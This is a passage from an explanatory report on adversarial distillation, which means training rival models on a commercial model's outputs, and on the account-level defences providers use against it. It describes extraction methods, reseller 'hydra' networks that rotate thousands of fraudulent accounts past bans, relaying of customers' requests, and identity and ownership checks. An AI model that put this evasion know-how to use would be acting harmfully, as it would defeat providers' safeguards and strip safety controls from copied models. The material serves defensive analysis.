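# Account-level defences against model distillation: identity checks, account linking, extraction classifiers and summarised reasoning

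## Distillation through a commercial interface and where a provider can act

Distillation trains one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. According to Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs*, the machine-learning researcher Rich Caruana and his team found in 2006 that a small classifier could learn from the labels a larger one produced and keep much of its knowledge, and Geoffrey Hinton and others introduced the idea of a teacher and a student in 2015. In 2019, researchers at the company Hugging Face distilled Google's language model BERT into DistilBERT, which was 40 percent smaller and 60 percent faster and kept 97 percent of the performance. Distillation is attractive because a student can take over much of what a large, expensive teacher does "with minimal performance loss", according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from the Frontier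 Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers.

Unlike BERT, which anyone could download, most of today's strongest models are available only through a commercial interface. Customers open an account and pay to send requests and receive text, but they never get the model itself. They can still train another model on that text, and doing so systematically without permission from the company that sells the access (the provider) is called adversarial distillation. Protecting the model's files does not prevent this, because the distiller needs only the text. The provider can control who gets an account, what the product displays, and what happens when an account looks suspicious. Most public information on the subject comes from the affected companies and the US government, which both have an interest in the matter, and outsiders can rarely check it.

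### What a student takes from a teacher

The simplest use of a teacher is to copy its answers. Suppose a company wants its model to get better at repairing code. It sends the teacher 50,000 descriptions of faulty programs, stores each beside the repair that came back, and trains the student to produce the repair when it receives the description. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning. For a request x and a teacher's answer consisting of the tokens (word fragments) y₁ to yₙ, training adjusts the student's parameters θ to minimise

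L(θ) = − Σₜ log p_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

so that each of the teacher's tokens becomes as probable as possible given the tokens before it. A company distilling its own model can do better than this, since it can also read the teacher's probabilities for every token it might have chosen, or its internal activations. An outsider, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, often has only the finished output.

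A teacher model can also grade the student's answers, in which case the student need not see any answers written by the teacher. In reinforcement learning, the student attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A few lines of code can score arithmetic. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, gives the harder example of judging whether someone has converted an entire codebase to another programming language with every interconnected feature intact. That requires a very capable judge, and a developer without one can pay to use one. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes requests that had its model Claude grade answers against a rubric, so that Claude served as the scoring function for another company's training.

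The third use is to have the teacher write tasks for reinforcement learning, which needs many problems, and good ones are scarce. Anthropic says that distillers seek tens of thousands of unique tasks. The student then learns from its own attempts at them. Developers combine these uses and add others, such as having the teacher filter errors out of a training set. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives in February 2026 that Chinese developers had moved on to multi-stage pipelines that combine data generation, cleaning and preference training, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. A provider's detector tuned only to long, copyable answers would therefore miss part of the traffic.

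When a distiller does want text to copy, the most valuable text is usually the reasoning trace, the intermediate working a model generates before its answer. The final answer to a hard mathematics problem may be a single number, and a student model trained only on that number has to find the method unaided, whereas the trace contains the method. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (2026) reports an internal test of how much traces help. The company started each run from the same pretrained student and compared training on what users normally see (final responses, summaries of the reasoning, tool interactions) with training that included the teacher's exact traces. After supervised fine-tuning, the students trained with exact traces generally did better on cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*.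 After further training, the trace-trained student led only when it could use the most computation tested, and the other student did better with less computation, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. This unreplicated test by one company suggests that traces are more useful to a distiller under some conditions, but how much more useful remains uncertain.

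### From small classifiers to language models

Copying a model through its paid interface is older than chatbots. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied the cloud services of the time, which sold predictions from simple models by the query. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which a customer's software sends requests.) The services returned a confidence value with each prediction, and for a common kind of classifier, logistic regression, that value gives the model away. The confidence is

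f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

so the quantity ln(f / (1 − f)) equals w·x + β, a linear equation in the unknown weights w and constant β. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknowns, and d + 1 queries will normally solve for them. Take a model with two inputs. The query (0, 0) returns 0.50, which gives β = 0; the query (1, 0) returns 0.73, so the first weight is about 1; the query (0, 1) returns 0.88, so the second is about 2. Three queries have copied the model.

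The researchers trained their own models as stand-ins for a victim's. On Amazon's service, they extracted an exact equivalent of one classifier with 650 queries in 70 seconds. A decision tree on the service BigML needed a different method and 4,013 queries, which would cost about $0.40 to $20 at BigML's minimum charge of $0.10 to $5 per thousand queries, depending on the subscription. When the researchers withheld the confidence values as a defence, extraction still reached over 99 percent agreement for several kinds of model, but needed up to 100 times as many queries.

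The research then spread to larger models. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025), a study of model stealing, cites 2019 work on extracting image classifiers, 2020 work on services built on BERT and 2021 work on image-translation models. A large language model is copied by training a student on its answers, without anyone solving equations for its parameters. The student learns to behave like the teacher only in the areas its developer asked about, so the developer needs many queries. Anthropic said that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and its response). That volume also gives the provider a chance to detect the attack, because millions of exchanges tend to leave patterns across many accounts, whereas 650 queries can come from one account without standing out.

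### Permitted and unauthorised distillation

Providers routinely distil their larger models into smaller, cheaper ones, and some sell distillation as a service. According to Techzine, OpenAI was encouraging developers to distil its leading models through its API in October 2024, and Google Cloud also has distillation offerings. Developers may also distil from openly published models whose licences allow it. CNAS cites the Allen Institute for AI, which used distillation to build its open model Olmo 3. Even *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes the technique as legitimate and useful in research.

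Permission separates the two cases, though writers draw the boundary differently. CNAS reserves "adversarial distillation" for unauthorised extraction that serves a foreign adversary. OpenAI's definition, reported in The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*, covers any systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to help develop another. The wider definition fits the observed cases better because Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes extraction attempts by researchers and private companies worldwide.

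A provider cannot tell from a request alone whether the user has permission to distil the model. Every method on the Frontier Model Forum's list also has benign uses. A software firm testing its own product might ask a model to grade answers, and a mathematics teacher might ask for worked steps. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells the model to act as an expert data analyst and support every insight with complete reasoning. It concedes that the prompt may look harmless on its own, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. The difficulty of judging requests individually is much of the case for account-level defences.

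### Why providers object, and the charge of double standards

Part of the motive for distillation is commercial. According to Anthropic, it gives a competitor powerful capabilities in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them independently. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the practice a form of intellectual property theft and says it does not typically endanger ordinary users.

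The other stated reason is safety. A provider trains its model to refuse some requests, runs classifiers that block others, and bans customers who persist. Someone who copies the model's abilities does not copy the classifiers or bans, and trained refusals carry over only to the extent that the distiller collects and keeps them. OpenAI adds that a student model trained on harmless outputs, such as ordinary coding and defensive security work, may still pick up skills useful to an attacker. The argument is sound if the student's developer does not add safeguards of their own. In testimony to the US Senate, Helen Toner (2026) accepted that distillation needs a response, but she wanted measures that also help against other threats, such as sharing threat intelligence and monitoring for misuse, rather than protection for companies' commercial position.

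Critics reply that these companies built their models from other people's work without asking. According to Computer Weekly, Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action over more than seven million pirated books, and OpenAI faces a dozen copyright cases in New York. Anthropic had told the US Copyright Office in 2023 that training on copyrighted works is fair use, partly because it transforms the material and does not prevent the sale of the originals. The magazine asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed materially from their own, and had received no answer by the time it published. American developers also train on the outputs of Chinese models. The start-up Thinking Machines reportedly used several models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its model Inkling, according to Tom's Hardware's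 *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*. The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has defended distillation as an important principle of open-source development.

The charge seriously weakens the claim of theft, which is legally weak anyway, at least under trade secret law. LawAI, a research institute, argues that mass distillers mostly receive the kind of output any legitimate customer could get, though it allows that hidden reasoning would be a different matter. The charge does much less to weaken the complaint about false identities and evaded bans. A commentary in War on the Rocks proposes sanctions on that basis, for industrial-scale fraud rather than for distillation as such. A provider's own past also has no bearing on whether an unsafeguarded copy is dangerous.

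### What the provider can see

When a customer deals directly with the provider, CNAS sorts the information available from each request into four groups. Prompt signals are the content of the request and the response. Identity signals include the API key, email address, payment card, billing address and account age. Business accounts may also share a workspace or organisation. Network signals are the internet address and whether it matches the country of registration. Behavioural signals build up over time, such as volume, templates repeated across accounts, and a sudden switch to a new model on its release day.

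Other routes give the model provider much less of this information. If the same customer uses Claude through Amazon's cloud platform, the request goes to Amazon, which promises customers that it does not share their inputs and outputs with model providers. Amazon then has nearly all the information, and Anthropic may have little or none. Amazon also has less reason to look for distillation, since a cloud platform profits from offering every leading model, including open models from the companies accused of distilling. An aggregator such as OpenRouter, which gives application developers one connection to many models, can replace the customer's credentials and network address with its own, and may spread the requests over several hosts, so that no host sees the whole volume. Reseller networks, which sell access through many accounts they control, also mix the distiller's requests with ordinary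 customers' translation and coding. No intermediary can hide the prompt itself from the model's host, even when the host cannot identify the customer, because the model has to receive the prompt in order to answer.

### Five points of action

An operator (the person or organisation behind a set of accounts, whatever names are on them) might register 300 accounts and send 200 requests a day from each, or 60,000 a day in total. The provider can first act at sign-up, where it decides how much proof of identity to demand. Anthropic says it tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes operators most commonly exploited. These checks also apply to honest students and founders.

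Any of the 300 accounts that get through will look like a small customer. The second step is therefore linking, in which the provider infers from shared payment methods, coordinated timing or common infrastructure that the accounts belong together, and treats them as one account cluster. A cluster does not prove wrongdoing, since a university or a large employer also produces one. The third step is therefore classification, in which a trained detector called an extraction classifier scores the requests, the accounts or the whole cluster for signs that someone is collecting training data.

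The fourth step is to show customers a short summary in place of the reasoning trace, which lowers the value of whatever an undetected operator collects. Unlike the other steps, this one needs no suspicion and works from the first request, but every customer loses the same information. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off, in which the outputs that make a model more useful can also make it easier to imitate. The fifth step is to respond to a suspected campaign with a ban, a restriction or, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, subtly altered answers. Waiting for more traffic makes the provider's judgement more reliable, but the operator keeps all the answers collected in the meantime, while a hasty ban may fall on a legitimate customer. In practice, providers take several of these steps at once. The Tribune reports that after a campaign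 in July 2026, OpenAI banned or restricted accounts, strengthened its sign-up controls, widened its monitoring for related networks and added protections for hidden reasoning.

Defences inside the model change the text it produces. A watermark leaves a statistical pattern that may later reveal which model a student was trained on, and altered sampling changes the teacher's choice of words so that its answers make poor training data. Account-level defences mostly leave the answers unchanged and control who receives them, how many they receive and how much of the reasoning is included.

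RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical measures alone are unlikely to remove the incentive to distil, even if they significantly raise the cost or spoil the resulting models. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign developers have also been getting around account controls by buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Identity checks and bans do little about logs sold by genuine customers, but if the provider displays only summaries of the model's reasoning, those logs won't contain the full reasoning.

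## How extraction campaigns get access

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. A Chinese developer who wants Claude's answers must therefore hide where the requests come from or get someone else to send them. A developer in a permitted country can open an account, and needs to hide its activity only when the volume of requests starts to attract attention.

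### Direct accounts, intermediaries and subscriptions

The simplest route is to use the provider's own API under a false name. The NSA, CISA and FBI also list cloud platforms and aggregators as routes, and note that aggregators automatically obscure user metadata. A distiller who uses an aggregator is therefore partly hidden without doing anything unusual.

Subscriptions are attractive because they can be cheaper than the API for heavy use. An API customer pays for every token, whereas a subscriber pays a flat monthly fee and may use the model up to some limit. If a $200 subscription allows usage that would cost $1,000 through the API, a company that buys 100 subscriptions and runs each one to its limit gets $100,000 worth of usage for $20,000. According to the agencies, Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers to save money.

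A large campaign uses several routes at once. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes central systems that send each request to whichever API, cloud platform or aggregator has quota to spare. The agencies say these systems switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. After a provider closes a set of direct accounts, the traffic may therefore appear to stop when it has only moved to a cloud platform, where the provider knows much less about the customer.

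Some developers don't need their own accounts. Anthropic's September 2026 report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* describes how the Chinese company SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. The vendors got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' conversations.

### Inside a reseller network

Most of the published cases involve reseller networks, which Chinese users call transfer stations. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on securing such intermediaries, describes how they handle a request. The customer's software sends the request to the intermediary's server with a key that the intermediary issued. The server checks that key, picks a provider account from its pool and forwards the request with that account's key. It then passes the answer back and records the tokens for billing. Legitimate gateways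 work the same way but differ in where their accounts come from and whether the provider has agreed to the resale.

Anthropic says the networks open thousands of accounts with false identities and fake or stolen payment cards. They also use API keys stolen from real companies, so a provider that blocks one of these keys also cuts off the company that owns it.

Gateway software normally spreads requests over a pool of accounts, limits how many each account carries and switches to another account when one fails. It can therefore handle a ban on a fraudulent account like any other account failure. If a provider bans 50 accounts in a network of 1,000 that each carry 100 requests a day, the gateway receives errors from those 50, marks them as unavailable and distributes their 5,000 daily requests over the other 950, adding about five to each. The buyers notice nothing, and the operator has time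 to register 50 replacements. Anthropic calls such a network a "hydra cluster" and says that one of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time.

The same server also mixes extraction requests with ordinary ones. Suppose a distiller buys 20,000 of the network's 100,000 daily requests and the rest come from students, programmers and translators. If the server assigns requests at random, an average account carries 80 ordinary requests and 20 that serve extraction, so its history is mostly ordinary work such as homework and debugging. Banning the account also affects people who may not know that they share it with a distiller, or that their reseller lacks permission to sell access.

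Several distillers can also share a network. Anthropic found that some of the accounts carrying Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. According to the same report, MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's, so Anthropic infers that its purpose is to harvest other people's exchanges. That inference is reasonable, but a reseller might also leave out Chinese models because its customers can already get them.

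### What outsiders have measured

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, independent researchers Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied the resale market from the buyer's side. They looked for "shadow APIs", services that sell indirect access to models in restricted regions under their own credentials and do not disclose how they reach the model. Among papers accepted at two large AI conferences in 2024, they found 92 projects whose published code called a language model's API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. They then searched GitHub for those shadow APIs' addresses, added any new ones they found, and repeated the search until no more turned up. This identified 17 services, which had been used in 187 papers.

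Individuals who did not properly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services. Only one service had a valid company registration in China, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results. Eleven ran on free software, mainly One API and its offshoot New API. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) reports 1.25 million downloads of New API. That count includes many legitimate installations, but with such software freely available, a new reseller has little engineering to do.

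Buyers do not always get the model they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 endpoints (a particular model at a particular service) from three of the services, using a method that identifies a model from its characteristic answers, and 11 failed. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to factual and reasoning questions from 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 with answers from the official models. Seven of the ten resellers that charged less than the official price differed from the official model on at least one type of question, as did two of the ten that charged the official price or more. With so few services, the gap could be chance (p = 0.07), and changed instructions or settings can also cause different answers.

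A distiller who buys access through a dishonest reseller may pay for Claude's answers but train on those of a cheaper model. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that extraction campaigns include elaborate quality checks meant to detect a provider's countermeasures. These checks would presumably also detect a reseller's substitution.

Neither study could measure how much resold traffic ends up in training data, because a reseller's customers cannot see one another. Wu and colleagues also left out services that had no English interface or took only cryptocurrency, and a Chinese developer buying in bulk may well prefer those. There is good independent evidence that the market exists, that most of its sellers are anonymous and that they come and go, but the only evidence of how much of the market serves extraction is statements by the providers and the US government.

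### The published cases

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three companies of running extraction campaigns against Claude, totalling more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax targeted coding and the use of software tools. Moonshot's targets were broader and included data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek concentrated on reasoning and on having Claude grade answers. It also asked for inoffensive rewordings of politically sensitive questions, which Anthropic believes were probably meant to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from such topics. Anthropic caught the MiniMax campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

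OpenAI complained to Congress in the same month, in the memo that described multi-stage training pipelines. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that both companies accused Chinese firms of wide-scale distillation. OpenAI had been making this accusation since early 2025, when it said that it and Microsoft had been banning accounts they suspected of distillation, and that DeepSeek was among the companies it had investigated, according to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*. The memo is useful mainly because it comes from a second provider, though that provider has the same interest in the matter.

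According to a news report carried by Euronext, Anthropic described the next, larger case in a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren. The company said that operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory had used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that the operators targeted software engineering and agentic reasoning, which is the planning a model does when it carries out a long task by itself.

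By September, Anthropic had raised the number to over 151 million exchanges for May to July. The two periods overlap, so the totals can't be added together. If both figures count the same kind of traffic, at least 122 million exchanges took place in the eight weeks after June 5, or about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 a day before. Either the campaign more than tripled its pace after the letter, or Anthropic later recognised traffic that it had missed. The September report does not reconcile the figures. According to the report, Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, but Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second pool.

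In the September report, Anthropic also says that Moonshot silently forwarded requests from its own customers to Claude and displayed Claude's answers as the work of its model Kimi. During one ten-day period, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and extracted training data from them. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to the company.

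A relay gives a distiller a source of good prompts. A developer that invents 300,000 programming tasks will probably repeat itself, and repetition is one sign of an extraction campaign. Real customers send varied requests about their actual work, along with confidential information. In the relayed traffic, Anthropic found internal code and live credentials from several large Chinese companies, sent by an engineer who believed they were using Kimi.

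DeepSeek did something similar, according to the same report, but only for selected customers. It checked incoming requests for text showing that they came from a coding tool such as Claude Code, and relayed requests from some of those users to Claude Opus. Anthropic counted over 12.1 million exchanges from DeepSeek in 14 days of July, roughly eighty times DeepSeek's total in the February report. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, then replayed their saved sessions through Claude to produce training data.

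Volumes like these are only a rough guide to how much training data a campaign collected. Anthropic attributes more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June to Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, and says that most of them were used to clean up text Zhipu had already extracted. A relayed request that Moonshot answered but did not save would have added nothing to its training data.

### Exchanges per account

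Dividing the number of exchanges by the number of accounts gives a rough idea of what the provider would have seen by looking at one account at a time.

| Campaign | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported February 2026 | not stated | over 16 million | about 24,000 | about 667 | unknown |
| Alibaba, April 22 to June 5, 2026 | 45 days | over 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | about 1,152 | about 26 |
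| Moonshot relay, 2026 | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 56 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi, March and April 2026 | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 267 | about 13 |

A programmer working with a coding agent can send 26 requests in a morning, and six a day would be light use for a student. An account in the Moonshot relay would have looked especially ordinary because real people had written its requests.

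A limit on each account does little against an operator who has many of them. If the operator holds N accounts and the provider allows L requests a day from each, the operator can collect up to

N × L

requests a day. With 25,000 accounts and a limit of 100, that comes to 2.5 million, almost four times what Alibaba's campaign averaged in the spring. To hold the campaign below its actual 640,000 a day, the provider would have had to set the limit under 26, which would stop a great many paying customers by lunchtime. The operator could then have registered more accounts.

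These averages cover the whole reported period and do not show how much an account sent per day before Anthropic banned it. If a typical Alibaba account survived for only five of the 45 days, it sent about 230 requests a day. Usage also varied between accounts. Anthropic says that Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts in the February case. Even if it used 999, they averaged some 3,400 exchanges each, compared with only about 570 for the other two companies' accounts.

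Some campaigns sent enough traffic through each account for a per-account limit to hinder them. On its busiest day, the Alibaba operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of at most about 860 per account. Zhipu rotated through 273 accounts during a ten-day extraction run. Anthropic attributes 3 million exchanges to the company over ten days in June but does not say whether they all came from those accounts. If they did, each account averaged about 1,100 a day. A per-account limit would force operators to obtain and pay for more accounts, but it cannot detect a campaign that already has enough accounts to stay under it.

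### Who was behind the accounts

Anthropic says it attributed the February campaigns to the three companies "with high confidence", using matching internet addresses, request metadata, signs of common infrastructure and, in some cases, observations by other companies in the industry. Anthropic traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior staff at Moonshot. For MiniMax, it also compared the timing of the traffic with the company's public product plans.

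That would be strong evidence if outsiders could inspect it, but Anthropic has published only descriptions, not the data. Its September report lists the domains and a network address used by a group of fake dating apps, so that other defenders can look for them, but includes no such list for the distillation cases. Publishing those details would show operators what had exposed them, which is a good reason to withhold them, but readers must still take the attributions on trust. News coverage adds little independent evidence. ThePrint, for example, attributes the figure of 151 million exchanges to Anthropic, and many outlets repeating that figure does not confirm it.

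Reseller networks make attribution harder. When Alibaba, DeepSeek and Xiaomi all send requests through the same accounts, the account and its network address identify the reseller at best. Identifying the company requires something in the request itself, such as metadata that names a researcher. That metadata shows who sent the request but not how the answer was used, and engineers at AI companies also use Claude to write ordinary software, as the NSA, CISA and FBI say MiniMax's did. Anthropic's claim that the harvested reasoning went into Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 therefore needs further evidence, and the report does not explain how Anthropic established it.

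In principle, outsiders could have checked the Moonshot relay more easily than any other case. During those ten days, anyone with a Kimi account could have compared Kimi's answers with Claude's, much as Wu and colleagues did with resellers. Anthropic published the claim only later, when the test may no longer have been possible.

The accused companies have said little that settles the matter. Alibaba did not immediately respond when reporters asked about the June letter. Moonshot denied in July that it had created its model Kimi K3 by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. That denial covered only one model and came before Anthropic published its account of the relay, so it does not answer that account. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought in July that it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had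 copied OpenAI's models. OpenAI has since linked people associated with Moonshot to a campaign that month against its hidden reasoning. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning rejected the American accusations as groundless and a smear, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic 揭 7 大 Claude 濫用類別 由網絡攻擊到導彈研發* (2026).

Anthropic's own report only partly supports the government's account of how Kimi K3 was trained. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available line, to train K3. Anthropic describes its Moonshot case as mostly involving Opus models, and the only company it names as having targeted Fable is Zhipu, which gave up because of the model's safeguards against cyber misuse. The agencies may have information from another source, such as a cloud platform or an aggregator. Moonshot denies the claim, and Anthropic's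 most detailed report on the subject does not confirm it.

### The advisory's dates

The agencies list twelve American models from which they say DeepSeek distilled data "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train its models R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve existed.

The oldest Claude model on the list, Claude 3.7, came out in February 2025. The two Gemini 2.5 previews followed in the spring, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Grok 4 in July, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in August, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after the period the agencies describe. None of the listed Claude, Gemini or Grok models came out early enough to have contributed to the original R1, though Engadget repeated the claim that all three families had. Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps the entry "GPT-4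 Mini" are early enough. OpenAI never sold a model called GPT-4 Mini, and the agencies may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024.

DeepSeek updated both models later, R1 in May 2025 and V3 in March and August, so some of the listed models could have contributed to a revision. That could explain why Claude 3.7 and the Gemini previews are on the list, but not GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, unless the agencies also got the end of the period wrong. Perhaps someone merged a list of every model DeepSeek had used during 2025 with a sentence about its two best-known products.

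The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b. OpenAI published that model's parameters under a permissive licence in 2025, so nobody needs a fraudulent account to train on its output. The agencies seem to have recorded which American models a company used without separating unauthorised extraction from permitted use.

These errors make the advisory poor evidence for what went into R1, though DeepSeek may still have used American models. For DeepSeek, the advisory lists models and skills but gives no account numbers or technical traces that might make up for the date errors. It is more reliable on access routes, because the release dates don't matter there and Anthropic describes the same transfer stations. But the agencies could have learned much of what they know from Anthropic and the other affected companies, so this agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems.

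## Verifying who the customer is

Banks must verify who their customers are before opening an account, a duty known as "know your customer", and AI providers have begun to do the same. Checks range from emailing a code to investigating who owns a company. Stronger checks are more burdensome for both sides, and even the strongest may not reveal whom the customer is working for, which is what a provider most wants to know about a suspected distiller.

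### From an email address to a passport

In the cheapest check, the provider sends a code to the customer's email address or phone. This shows only that the customer can read messages sent there. The check takes the customer less than a minute and costs the provider a few cents at most. Email addresses are free and one person can hold dozens, so an email check keeps out only careless automated sign-ups. Phone numbers cost money, which slows down an operator who needs thousands of them, but the provider learns little about the holder from a number.

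A successful card payment shows that the card issuer approved the charge, and it usually comes with a billing address and a country. Paying customers have to enter these details anyway, so the check adds almost no work for them. But the issuer, not the provider, knows the cardholder, and a stolen card works until its owner or the bank notices. A genuine card may also belong to someone other than the user. People in Russia, where Anthropic does not offer Claude, often pay for subscriptions through intermediaries, according to Kommersant's *Нейросеть ввела паспортный контроль* (2026). Payment details become more useful later, when the provider looks for accounts that share them.

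An identity check asks the customer to photograph a passport or driving licence and then take a live selfie. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026) describes users turning their heads and blinking for the camera, which helps the software distinguish a living person from a photograph. The software also checks the document for signs of forgery and compares its portrait with the selfie. A fraudster can therefore attack either the document or its connection to the rightful holder, as the verification company Regula points out in a survey covered by Biometric Update's *Crypto pushes identity beyond KYC and into the transaction*. The cryptocurrency firms in that survey worried more about document fraud than about AI-generated faces.

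The identity check takes the customer a few minutes. Business Today's *Anthropic may ask for your ID to use Claude* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prompts estimated about two minutes. An early version of Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* gave the time as "under five" minutes. The provider pays a verification company and loses the customers who give up or refuse.

An identity check shows the provider that a particular person took part on a particular day, but not who will use the account next week. How many accounts one person may verify therefore matters as much as the quality of the check. An operator who wants 25,000 verified accounts, about as many as Anthropic counted in the Alibaba campaign, needs 25,000 people if each may verify one account, but only 2,500 if each may verify ten.

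### Companies and their owners

For a business customer, the provider can check that the company exists and that the applicant is authorised to act for it. Under *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI asks for the company's current address and its legal name exactly as it appears in official records. It may also request a tax or registration number and proof of authority, compare these details with public registers, and screen the company for risk. An established firm already has these documents but has to gather them, and the provider may need staff to read documents from dozens of countries.

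Company registers are poorly connected across countries. *The Know-Your-Business Business* (Birch, 2026) explains that national registration numbers are unique only within one country. The closest thing to a worldwide number is the Legal Entity Identifier, which regulators introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. It comes with a record of the company's direct and ultimate parents, updated yearly. Just over three million entities have one, while a single commercial database tracks more than 625 million companies, so about one company in 200 has the identifier. Most are companies that financial regulation requires to get one, and a small software start-up is unlikely to have one.

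A registration also proves only that somebody registered a company. The reseller that MiniMax allegedly set up through a shell company could have passed this check with genuine papers. To find MiniMax, the provider would have had to identify the reseller's beneficial owners, meaning the people or companies that ultimately own and control it.

In September 2025, Anthropic banned organisations whose ownership puts them under the control of a region where it does not sell, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). The ban includes any entity more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those regions. Anthropic gave distillation as one of its reasons. According to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025), Anthropic was the first major US AI company to announce such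 a rule publicly, and the rule could cost it hundreds of millions in revenue.

Indirect ownership takes some working out. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60 percent of a holding company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a software firm in Ireland. Multiplying the stakes gives the Chinese company

0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

or 36 percent of the Irish firm, which is below the threshold. But the Chinese company controls the holding company, and the holding company controls the Irish firm. Anthropic's announcement contains no formula for such cases. Since it bans control in general and gives majority ownership as one example, the Irish firm is presumably barred too.

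Anthropic would first have to find out about the Chinese shareholder. On its current verification page, it tells organisations to have ready a legal name, an address, a registration number and the applicant's own identity document, but not a record of shareholders. Anthropic may investigate owners in some cases without announcing it. For most customers, though, the ownership rule probably works as a contract term that lets Anthropic close an account when it learns who owns the customer.

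### Discounted programmes

Students, researchers and start-ups often get access on easier terms. Didit's *Business Verification for AI API Access* describes programmes that offer free credits, higher usage limits and early access to new capabilities, and says they traditionally require the least proof. Didit sells verification, so it has an interest in making this claim, but Anthropic announced tighter checks on such accounts in February 2026, which supports it.

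Free credits also remove the payment check, because an applicant who pays nothing does not have to provide a working card. If a programme gave each start-up $5,000 in credits (an assumed figure), an operator with 100 fake start-ups would get $500,000 of free usage.

Anthropic did not say what the tighter checks consisted of. Each obvious method would turn away some of the people the programmes are for. A university email address is easy to check but shows only that the applicant can read that mailbox. Requiring a registration number excludes founders who have not yet set up a company. Confirmation from a supervisor or an investor would be better evidence, but somebody has to contact that person and check that they are real.

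Anthropic has since published more of its procedure for verifying security researchers. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) reports that Anthropic's ordinary models block most security work, and that on October 6, 2026 the company expanded a programme that lifts some of those blocks for verified organisations. Applicants choose among three tiers of access and must let Anthropic retain their data to monitor for misuse. The highest tier also requires a review involving the US government. Few distillers would want that much scrutiny, but the procedure is far too burdensome for checking who qualifies for a student discount.

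### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

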